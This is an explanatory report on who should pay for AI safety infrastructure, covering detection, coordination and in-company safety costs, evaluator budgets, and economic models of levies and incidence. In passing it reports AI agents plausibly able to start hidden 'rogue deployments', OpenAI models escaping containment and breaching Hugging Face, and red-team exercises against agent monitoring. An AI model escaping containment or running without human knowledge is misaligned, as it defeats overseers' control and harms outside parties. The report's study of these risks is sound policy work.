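# Who should pay for AI safety infrastructure: funding detection, coordination and safety work inside AI companies

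## What AI safety infrastructure is and why payment is disputed

AI safety infrastructure is the lasting staff, tools, computing power and institutions for finding dangerous behaviour and misuse of AI systems, coordinating between companies and states, and doing safety work inside AI companies. Most of it is new. Who should pay for it is an open question that became pressing in the autumn of 2026.

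That September, the leading developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) agreed to let outsiders look more closely at their work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to admit evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, quickly endorsed the idea, and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord with a similar pledge. Nobody settled who would fund the evaluators. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026). He asked who would pay evaluators, what business model could sustain them, and whether an evaluator that published an unflattering report would lose its customers.

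Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". For now it would pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, though it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A month later, Anthropic listed financial independence among the things an evaluator needs in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Meanwhile METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, was negotiating to do similar work at Anthropic with its own funds, which came from donations, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

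### The three functions

Evaluators are only part of the bill. The work falls into detection, coordination and lab overhead, and different people do each of them today.

Detection covers testing, monitoring and incident reporting meant to reveal dangerous AI behaviour or misuse. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one example, the first Frontier Risk Report. For it, METR's staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies use those models themselves. They concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Developers also run tests in-house, and a handful of small organisations do detection work from outside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*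 (November 2026) lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire among them.

Coordination happens through bodies or agreements that let developers or states share information, set common rules or check compliance. Much less of it exists. One example is the White House accord, a single page of voluntary promises. Another is the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group mentioned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic has acknowledged that no standards exist for what an evaluator working inside a company may see or how it should report its findings. People have to be paid to write such rules, revise them as models change and check that companies follow them, and nobody has clearly taken on this work.

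Lab overhead is what safety costs a developer internally: staff, computing power, delay, and support for outside reviewers. When METR began its work at Anthropic in October 2026, six of its employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic still bears the cost of hosting the evaluators, including the time its own employees spend answering their questions. A budget for outside evaluation that counts only the evaluators' expenses will therefore be too low.

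### Public goods, externalities and free riding

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues in March 2025, uses the economics of public goods to examine why the market doesn't supply all this. Economists classify goods by whether the provider can exclude people who haven't paid and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

An oil reserve is a private good, because its owner can keep others out and a barrel burned by one person is unavailable to anyone else. A satellite network is a club good, because the operator can exclude non-subscribers but one more subscriber doesn't reduce the service for the others. Ocean fish are a common good, open to everyone and easy to exhaust. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example, and eradicating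 a disease is another.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that AI safety fits that last description only in part. Computing power, research funding and specialist staff are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. But the knowledge that safety research produces tends to spread, and nobody can limit the benefits of a lower risk of disaster to paying customers. Because these most valuable outputs mostly have no price, a company that buys the inputs cannot charge everyone who benefits.

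An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. Both kinds occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share open-source software. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear any of the risk of OpenAI's work. Two METR employees and a contractor then produced a report on what had gone wrong, and METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for this. Other developers can also learn from such a report, which METR's donors in effect paid for.

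Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. A developer bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only some of the benefit, so it has a reason to spend too little and hope that its competitors spend more. Blomquist and colleagues see the same problem between states. A government that expects its rival to invest in offensive AI capabilities will hesitate to spend on safety, even if both countries would be better off with safer systems.

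### Four developers and one monitoring system

Suppose four developers could use a shared monitoring system, such as one that spots a criminal group as it moves from one company's model to another's. The system costs 10 units to build, and each developer gains 4 units from it, whether or not that developer helped pay.

| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
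|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | (none) |

No developer will build the system alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 4, a loss of 6. The four together would gain 16 for the same 10, so if they split the cost evenly, each would come out 1.50 ahead.

The right-hand column shows the problem. Three developers can cover the cost and still come out slightly ahead, but the one that stays out keeps its full 4, so each of the four would prefer to be that one. The project is still possible. Once exactly three have committed, none of them gains by leaving, because the remaining two would lose money by continuing and would drop the plan. But it is hard to get three to commit when all four have a reason to wait.

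If one developer in the example gained 12 instead of 4, it would build the system by itself, and the others would benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called this a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues think that powerful states may sometimes act as that developer does, for instance by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that great powers acting alone may also intensify the race between them.

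The other change is to exclude developers that do not pay, which makes the monitoring system a club good. The non-payer's 4 then drops to zero, so all four developers have a reason to join, and an ordinary subscription can fund the system. But excluded developers go unmonitored. Some safety work has what economists call a weakest-link structure, in which an unsafe system anywhere puts everybody at risk, so a club that excludes careless developers may leave out the ones that most need monitoring.

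Now suppose the system also prevents crimes against people outside the four companies, and that this benefit is worth 24. The total benefit is then 40. If the system costs 10, this changes little, because the developers would build it anyway if they could agree on how to split the bill. But if it costs 20, they will turn it down even if they cooperate perfectly, because together they gain only 16, although the system is worth twice its cost to society as a whole.

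A pooled fund, which several companies pay into and an independent administrator spends, can overcome free riding among developers, but it does not make them take the public's benefit from safety work into account. Covering that benefit requires public money, a legal duty, or a way to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a more general version of this for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Let V(B) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity B, which rises with the amount I that someone invests in it, and let C(I) be the cost. Society does best by investing until the next unit of spending brings in exactly what it costs:

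V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private benchmark maker captures only a fraction α of the value, somewhere between 0 and 1, so it stops earlier:

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

In the example with the public included, a single developer captures 4 out of 40, so α is 0.1. An investor with that share would stop spending when one more dollar would still be worth about ten dollars to society. It is hard to dispute that this investor spends too little from society's point of view, since that follows from α being less than one. The size of the shortfall depends on α, which the model does not provide for any real test. A fund would need that number to decide how much to add to private spending.

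The same model implies that detection is a running cost, so a one-off grant would pay only for a test that becomes outdated. As AI models improve, they solve the easy questions in a benchmark, and a question that every model gets right can't show which model is more capable. Only questions near the limit of current ability are still useful for this. Writing them takes scarce experts, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacing outdated questions to rise as the models get better.

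### Why one source of money is unlikely to be enough

A developer recoups part of what it spends on lab overhead. Making a model more reliable also makes it a better product, so a company has commercial reasons to do some of this work. Blomquist and colleagues class reliability work and alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) as safety research closely tied to making AI more capable. They describe tools for detecting harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms as easier to separate from capabilities. The market probably underfunds this separable work more, though a company that fears a scandal will pay for some of it.

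The distinction matters for subsidies because public money for "safety research" in general would partly go to projects that developers had already planned for business reasons. It would also reward what the same paper calls safety-washing, the practice of describing capability work in the language of safety. Separable work is safer to subsidise, partly because an outsider can check that it happened.

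Shared detection benefits all developers. For example, a good test for whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon is as useful to the fourth company that runs it as to the first. The table describes this situation, which suggests some form of joint payment, with public money added where the developers' combined gain is less than the cost.

Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who never use AI and people in countries with no AI developers. Detection, coordination and safety work inside AI companies all contribute to this. The case for funding coordination between states probably depends on this shared benefit more than the case for the other two does, because checking that governments keep an agreement earns very little for any particular company. The best way to distribute the money also depends on the task. A breakthrough in proving mathematically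 that software behaves as specified would need to happen only once, which favours large grants to a few strong teams. Basic monitoring has to exist wherever people build or deploy advanced AI, including places that cannot afford it.

If AI safety is described as a good that belongs to everyone, then everyone might be expected to pay for it, and the few companies that create the danger could avoid responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues, who use this framing themselves, warn that it could dilute the accountability of leading developers and states. They also worry that companies will invest less if others expect them to give away safety advances that they paid to develop. They advise matching the remedy to the problem, so that no one waits for a treaty before asking for something that a single company can do alone.

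That is sensible, but it does not fully answer the objection. The public-good analysis explains who benefits from safety and why there will be too little of it, but not who ought to pay. A factory's neighbours benefit when it filters its smoke, yet few people would conclude that the neighbours should buy the filter.

### The possible payers

Developers are the obvious candidates to pay, whether from their own budgets, into a pooled fund or through a compulsory charge. Their customers may end up bearing the cost through higher prices. A charge could instead fall on chip and cloud companies, which sell developers computing power and have profited from the boom. Insurers that cover AI accidents would have a reason to pay for inspections, because inspections could prevent damage they would otherwise have to cover.

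Donors already pay for some of this work. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Taxpayers could fund public bodies that do the work themselves or hire others to do it. Groups of states could share the cost of institutions that no single government wants to fund alone, or that rival states would not trust if one government funded them alone.

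## Estimating what the work costs

One way to estimate what this work costs is to list the tasks, decide how many people each one needs, then add up pay, computing power, secure facilities and a reserve. Economists have also tried to estimate how much it would be worth paying to make a catastrophe less likely. This section starts with the first method because an office needs that kind of estimate to operate.

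### From a list of tasks to a budget

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has estimated what CAISI would need in order to carry out all the tasks the Trump administration set for it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP sorted those tasks into four lines of work and estimated the cost of each. It spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies.

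IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It would write baseline standards and test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million a year and carry out all its tasks. It would test more often and more thoroughly, work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and help set up a centre where banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks.

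| Equipped CAISI | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI developments and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing power (the remainder) | about $32 million |
| Total | up to $84 million |

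The estimates in the table depend most on the cost of one employee. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the pay at the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries, and gets about $350,000. At that rate, the $52 million total for the four lines of work would pay for about 150 people.

IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and a further 10% for overhead. It adds 10% of the resulting sum for outside contracts and 8% for computing power. In an $84 million budget, that is about $7 million for contracts and a little under $6 million for computing.

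Several assumptions keep the total down. IFP expects other agencies to share the work of building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it assigns few people to tests of general ability because industry already does those well. It also assumes that a finished test "can run for many years before needing major updates", so that engineers can move on to other work. That last assumption looks optimistic, because Esposito and Zhang's model of benchmarks implies that as AI models improve, fewer of a test's questions can distinguish between them. If CAISI had to rebuild its tests every year or two, the $24.6 million for developing them would be a permanent cost and might well grow.

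IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI as the UK does. This is a weaker argument than the list of tasks, because testing a model takes the same work in a large country as in a small one. The size of the federal budget is therefore a poor guide to how many testers CAISI needs.

### What existing bodies receive

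People often quote the budgets of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and METR side by side, but the figures measure different things.

| Body | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | Allocation for one year, 2025/26 |
| AISI | £60 million a year | Planned allocation for each of the four years to 2029/30, £240 million in all |
| AISI | £120 million | Addition announced in October 2026 as a lump sum |
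| CAISI | up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| CAISI | $10 million | Loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| CAISI | $28 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 |
| METR | about $71 million | Donors' commitments, raised over six months |

The £66 million for AISI is already out of date. In October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published plans that cut the figure to £60 million from April 2026 and described the money as enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). A year later the government announced the extra £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI received it in equal parts over the three years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million.

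CAISI's $10 million is a ceiling. The spending law's explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. IFP puts the working budget at about $15 million a year by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. But a loan is a poor guide to what an office can spend every year. The fund set a minimum repayment of 50% for new investments in 2024 and has prioritized full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

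The White House requested $28 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The request is close to the cost of IFP's limited version. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, told a hearing that he thinks it needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). As of November, Congress had not settled the 2027 figure.

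Donors have promised METR $71 million. METR's *Updates* say that the money will fund risk assessments, incident investigations and studies of AI systems that improve themselves, among other things. The $71 million is not an annual budget, and doubling it to get a yearly figure would be even more misleading, since fundraising does not continue at the same pace all year.

AISI is probably the best check on IFP's estimate, because it is a working office of about the right size. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, so its £66 million (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) comes to at most $860,000 for each of them. IFP's equipped CAISI would spend about $560,000 per technical employee. Policy staff and other work that IFP's plan does not include may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to suspect that $84 million is on the low side for 150 technical people.

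### The main cost drivers

Pay is the first cost to estimate, because evaluators and developers compete for the same people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Many of AISI's technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. IFP acknowledges that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff, whom CAISI would have to pay above the ordinary federal cap. Raising average pay by $100,000 in an office of 150 people adds $15 million a year.

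Spending on computing power is harder to predict. IFP's 8% may be enough for an office that mostly runs standard tests on models that developers give it access to. But a model's performance depends partly on the software around it, such as the tools it can use, so testers have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do at its best. Each attempt uses computing power and produces long records that someone has to read.

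The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab gives an idea of how large this cost can become. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it will need more computing power than an evaluator of the same size. But a budget for the lab that listed only the cash would leave out up to two thirds of its resources. An evaluator that relied on such credits would also depend on the companies it was testing.

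The cost also depends on how often models change. Between March and early November 2026, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two evaluations of models before their release, and two exercises in which its staff attacked a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. All eight concerned just two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The exercise at Anthropic took one METR employee three weeks, which costs about $20,000 at IFP's rate. The larger expense is keeping enough skilled people on the payroll to start such work at short notice and repeat it when the company changes its systems.

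Regular reviews of a whole company may be easier to budget for than tests of each new model, because an evaluator could plan its staffing in advance, though it would still have to respond to incidents. METR favours regular reviews because they also cover models that a company uses only internally.

Evaluators also have to protect the information developers share with them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models on its account, and that others later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that none of them reached sensitive information. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so security needs its own line in the budget from the start.

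### What would it be worth paying?

A bottom-up budget shows what the listed tasks cost, but not whether they are worth it or whether the list should be ten times longer. Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, addresses this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

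Jones's model replaces that "if" with an assumption about how well the spending works. A typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of T years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit from consuming c, V is the value of life after the period, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of safety spending gains exactly as much as it costs in lost consumption:

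u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Jones assumes that the risk falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Because α is hard to judge intuitively, Jones sets it using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on reducing it.

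In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
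|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the table, a higher risk always justifies more spending. Greater effectiveness justifies more only up to a point, because it is better to keep most of the money if it does little to reduce the risk, and a smaller sum is enough if it does a lot. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

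These percentages look too high. On the baseline assumptions, half of a 1% risk can be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP removes half of that, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, and it costs $85,000 per person. The first dollars do more good than later ones in this model, but even if every dollar did as much good as the first, a year's GDP would buy only about $35,000 of benefit per person. Yet the recommended spending in the model is more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade.

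The cause seems to be mismatched units. Jones measures income over the whole ten-year period but values life in years of consumption, so life counts for about ten times too much relative to money. With both in ten-year units, the same formula gives zero spending at a 1% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so large sums may still be justified, but the case for them depends on a higher risk than his baseline.

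The correction does not affect his simpler argument, that people who value their own lives in the usual way should be willing to pay a lot to remove such a risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. Neither argument includes evidence of how well the money would work. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. A guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve is not much help in deciding on the first $100 million.

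For a budget of that size, it is easier to start with the cost and calculate the reduction in risk that would justify it. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. If we value each life at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The programme is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by about three in ten million.

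A programme can fail to meet even that low standard, because better tests don't reduce the risk if nobody acts on the results. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the US government's decision to block two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. More money for testing would not have given those evaluations more influence.

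### An illustrative budget for six developers

The budget below illustrates what it might cost a single public or nonprofit body to oversee six developers. Most of its numbers are assumptions that a planner should replace. Each employee costs $350,000 in the low case, as in IFP's estimate, and $500,000 in the high case, to compete better with developers' pay.

| Annual cost, in millions of dollars | Low case | High case |
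|---|---|---|
| Reviewers working inside the companies | 4.2 (12 people) | 18.0 (36 people) |
| Building, updating and running tests | 7.7 (22 people) | 30.0 (60 people) |
| Investigating incidents | 1.4 (4 people) | 7.0 (14 people) |
| Standards, reports and coordination | 2.1 (6 people) | 10.0 (20 people) |
| Management, legal and operations | 2.1 (6 people) | 10.0 (20 people) |
| Computing power | 1.8 (12 models) | 22.5 (30 models) |
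| Outside specialists | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Secure rooms and information security | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Reserve | 2.3 (10%) | 23.0 (20%) |
| Total | 25.4 | 138.0 |

The low case assumes that each developer has two reviewers and releases two major models a year, with $150,000 of computing power per model. The high case assumes six reviewers, the number of METR employees who received access to Anthropic's internal systems in October 2026, and five major models a year, with $750,000 of computing power per model. The cost per employee already includes ordinary office space, so the security line covers only security measures that ordinary offices lack.

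Per developer, the total is about $4 million in the low case and $23 million in the high one. Staffing accounts for most of the difference. Going from 50 employees to 150 adds $35 million at the lower rate per employee, and the higher rate adds another $22.5 million. A planner should therefore decide how many people need to be inside each company, and what they will do there, before debating salaries. More computing power and a larger reserve add about $21 million each.

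The low total is close to IFP's $26 million for a limited CAISI, but this does not confirm either figure, since both use the same cost per employee. Even the high case may set aside too little for incidents. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the UK's 2026 Budget included £40 million to set up a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. That unit will serve a whole country, so its cost is not directly comparable, but serious investigations could use up the incident reserve.

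The table leaves out what the six companies spend on hosting reviewers and answering their questions. It also leaves out safety compute, the computing power that developers use for their own safety research and safeguards.

### Common budgeting errors

The easiest mistake is to treat promised money as money spent. The Bloomberg column in Mint mentions AISI's promised £240 million and its annual budget of about £66 million in the same sentence. The £240 million covers the four years after the £66 million year, so it would be wrong to add the figures or divide one by the other. Loans can also be counted twice, once when the office spends the money and again when it repays it from a later budget.

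Budgets tend to leave out computing power that developers donate, because no invoice arrives. In the high case above, free access to models would make the body look $22.5 million cheaper. If a developer withdrew its credits after a critical report, the body would have to find the money or stop testing. A budget should therefore list donated computing at its replacement cost and record who provides it.

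Start-up costs come on top of the annual totals. A new body has to recruit staff, build secure rooms and write software for running tests before it can finish its first review. In the illustration, this might add $5 million in the low case and $30 million in the high one. A new body can avoid some of this cost by using existing software. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit has adopted it. Hiring is slow, so a body that receives the same amount every year will probably be short of money for equipment at the beginning while part of its salary budget goes unspent. Its funders should let it move money between the two and carry some over into the next year.

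## Deciding who should bear the cost

The illustrative budget for overseeing six developers was $25 million to $138 million a year. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), AI and cloud companies are spending on the next generation of systems. There are four common views about who should pay: whoever creates the risk, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whoever benefits from safety, or whoever can best afford it.

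### Charging whoever creates the risk

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax can correct a market in which companies ignore the harm they do to others. A factory that pays for each tonne of smoke has a reason to emit less. Ideally the charge per tonne equals the harm from one more tonne, so that the factory weighs that harm like any other cost. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI and count catastrophic risk among the harms that developers impose on others.

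Under Pigou's principle, developers should bear most of the cost, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Customers who use a model recklessly also create risk, while chip and cloud companies contribute less directly. A government that hosts developers without regulating them arguably creates risk for other countries, but a country with no AI industry creates very little.

A charge that only pays for oversight would be far smaller than the one Pigou had in mind, which would equal the expected harm. If a developer's work adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a catastrophe that kills every American, the expected harm at $10 million a life is $3.4 billion a year. That is about 25 times the high-case budget for all six developers together. Nobody can measure such a probability well, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge, so a charge equal to the harm would depend on a guess. A charge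 that covers a budget avoids this problem, but it does less to change behaviour, because a developer owes the same $23 million a year however careful it is.

Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as the price of carrying on as before. That is tolerable for smoke but not for irreversible harm, so a tax can't replace rules about what developers may release.

### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

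The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents*, under which the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a US Supreme Court case. A manufacturer sold bare metal turbines, and another company added parts containing asbestos. Workers who inhaled the asbestos sued the turbine manufacturer for failing to warn them. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable, because the maker of a whole product is often in a better position to warn of its dangers than the maker of a part. Sharkey thinks the developer of an image generator might have a similar duty if it learned that customers were adapting the product to make abusive images of children.

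The cheapest party under Calabresi's test varies with the harm. For flaws in a model itself, it is usually the developer, which can fix them once for everybody. Other harms depend on how someone uses the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the businesses that adapt models work closest to where the harm occurs but are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. A cloud company might be the cheapest party for a few tasks, such as checking the identity of a customer who wants to rent thousands of chips. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds, from the economics of accident law, that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any of them that faces no cost will do too little.

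The market may already put more pressure on AI developers' customers than on the developers to pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells AI access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer's safety training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only itself. In the model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend less than would maximise those profits, because it cannot charge the agencies for the full value of its work.

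Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Many victims of a catastrophe would not be customers, so the developer would probably capture an even smaller share of the benefit of preventing one. This is a reason to charge developers before charging the businesses that buy from them.

It would be better to charge a developer the same fee whatever its evaluators find than to charge more for each problem it reports. Ramakrishnan argues that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing those risks. A fee that rose with each reported problem would have the same effect.

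### Charging those who benefit or can afford it

In the earlier example of a shared monitoring system, the four developers would refuse to fund a system that cost 20 because they would gain only 16 between them, even though the public would gain 24. If everyone paid in proportion to what they gained, taxpayers would pay 12 and each developer 2, and all of them would gain more than they paid.

Developers also benefit from one another's safety work because they share a reputation. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). Chip and cloud companies would also suffer if such an accident led governments to restrict AI, and customers might lose services they depend on.

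The weakness of charging beneficiaries is that potential victims have to pay too. A country without AI developers benefits from safety work largely because it is protected from harm by products made elsewhere. That is a poor reason to charge it, although it might choose to contribute in return for access to test results.

Charging companies according to their ability to pay would require contributions from the chip and cloud companies that have profited from the AI boom. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the risks of very large models, because the harm can be too diffuse to trace to any one use. But profit is a poor guide to risk. A developer that loses money can still train a dangerous model, and a company may be profitable because it sells chips for harmless purposes. Ability to pay is more useful for deciding who should get a discount than who should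 owe money.

| Possible payer | Creates the risk? | Can prevent harm cheaply? | Benefits from safety? | Can afford to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes | Yes, for flaws in the model | Yes | Usually |
| Customers | Through careless use or misuse | Yes, for errors in their own use | Yes | Some can |
| Chip and cloud companies | Indirectly | For a few tasks, such as checking who rents chips | Yes | The largest can |
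| Taxpayers | Mostly no | Only through their government | Yes | In richer countries |
| Other countries | If they host developers | If they host developers | Yes | Some can |

The case for charging developers is strongest under the first two principles, which are also the ones that give a payer a reason to act more safely. Developers are therefore the natural starting point, but the company that is charged may not be the one that ultimately bears the cost.

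### Who bears a charge after prices adjust

Suppose a government charges 10 cents for every hour that a developer rents an AI chip from a cloud company. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing such a charge after prices and wages adjust. For a small charge in a competitive market, the buyers' share is roughly

buyers' share = Es / (Es + Ed)

Ed is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Es is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price they receive rises by 1%.

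If Ed is 0.5 and Es is 1.5, the buyers' share is 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 75%. Developers pay 7.5 cents more per hour and cloud companies receive 2.5 cents less. If a chip shortage means that cloud companies can hardly expand and Es is only 0.1, the buyers' share falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17%. Developers then pay 1.7 cents more and cloud companies receive 8.3 cents less. The side that finds it harder to adjust bears more of the charge, so a charge that starts during a shortage will probably shift from cloud companies to developers as new data centres open.

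This result is the same whichever side legally owes the money, as Weyl and Fabinger (2012) explain in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*. In the first case, if the developers had to send the 10 cents to the government themselves, the rental price would fall by 2.5 cents and they would still be 7.5 cents worse off. The choice between billing developers and billing cloud companies for the same chip-hours therefore depends mainly on which is easier to collect from.

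The market for the most capable models has only a few sellers, so the competitive formula fits it badly. Weyl and Fabinger extend the analysis to such markets. In the simplest case, each unit costs c to supply, and demand falls linearly with price, reaching zero at a. A single seller maximizes its profit by setting its price at (a + c)/2. A charge of t per unit raises its cost to c + t, so its best price rises by t/2. With n identical sellers that each choose how much to sell, the price rises by t · n/(n + 1).

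| Sellers | Price rise for a $1 charge | Customers' loss per $1 raised | Sellers' loss per $1 raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Three equal sellers | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Many competing sellers | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |

With one seller, customers and the seller together lose $1.50 for every dollar the government receives. A seller with market power already keeps sales low to keep the price high, and the charge reduces sales further. The size of the price increase also depends heavily on the straight-line assumption. If every 1% increase in price instead cut sales by 3%, a single seller facing the same $1 charge would raise its price by $1.50. Any claim that customers will bear exactly half of an AI levy therefore needs evidence about how they respond to prices.

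All of these figures are for charges on each unit sold. In Tsoy's model, a fee per token (a short piece of text that an AI model processes) raises the cost of each use, so customers use the AI model less, but a flat subscription doesn't change how much they use it. By the same reasoning, a flat annual levy gives a developer no reason to raise its prices, because its most profitable price stays the same. The developer's owners bear the levy unless it drives the company out of the market.

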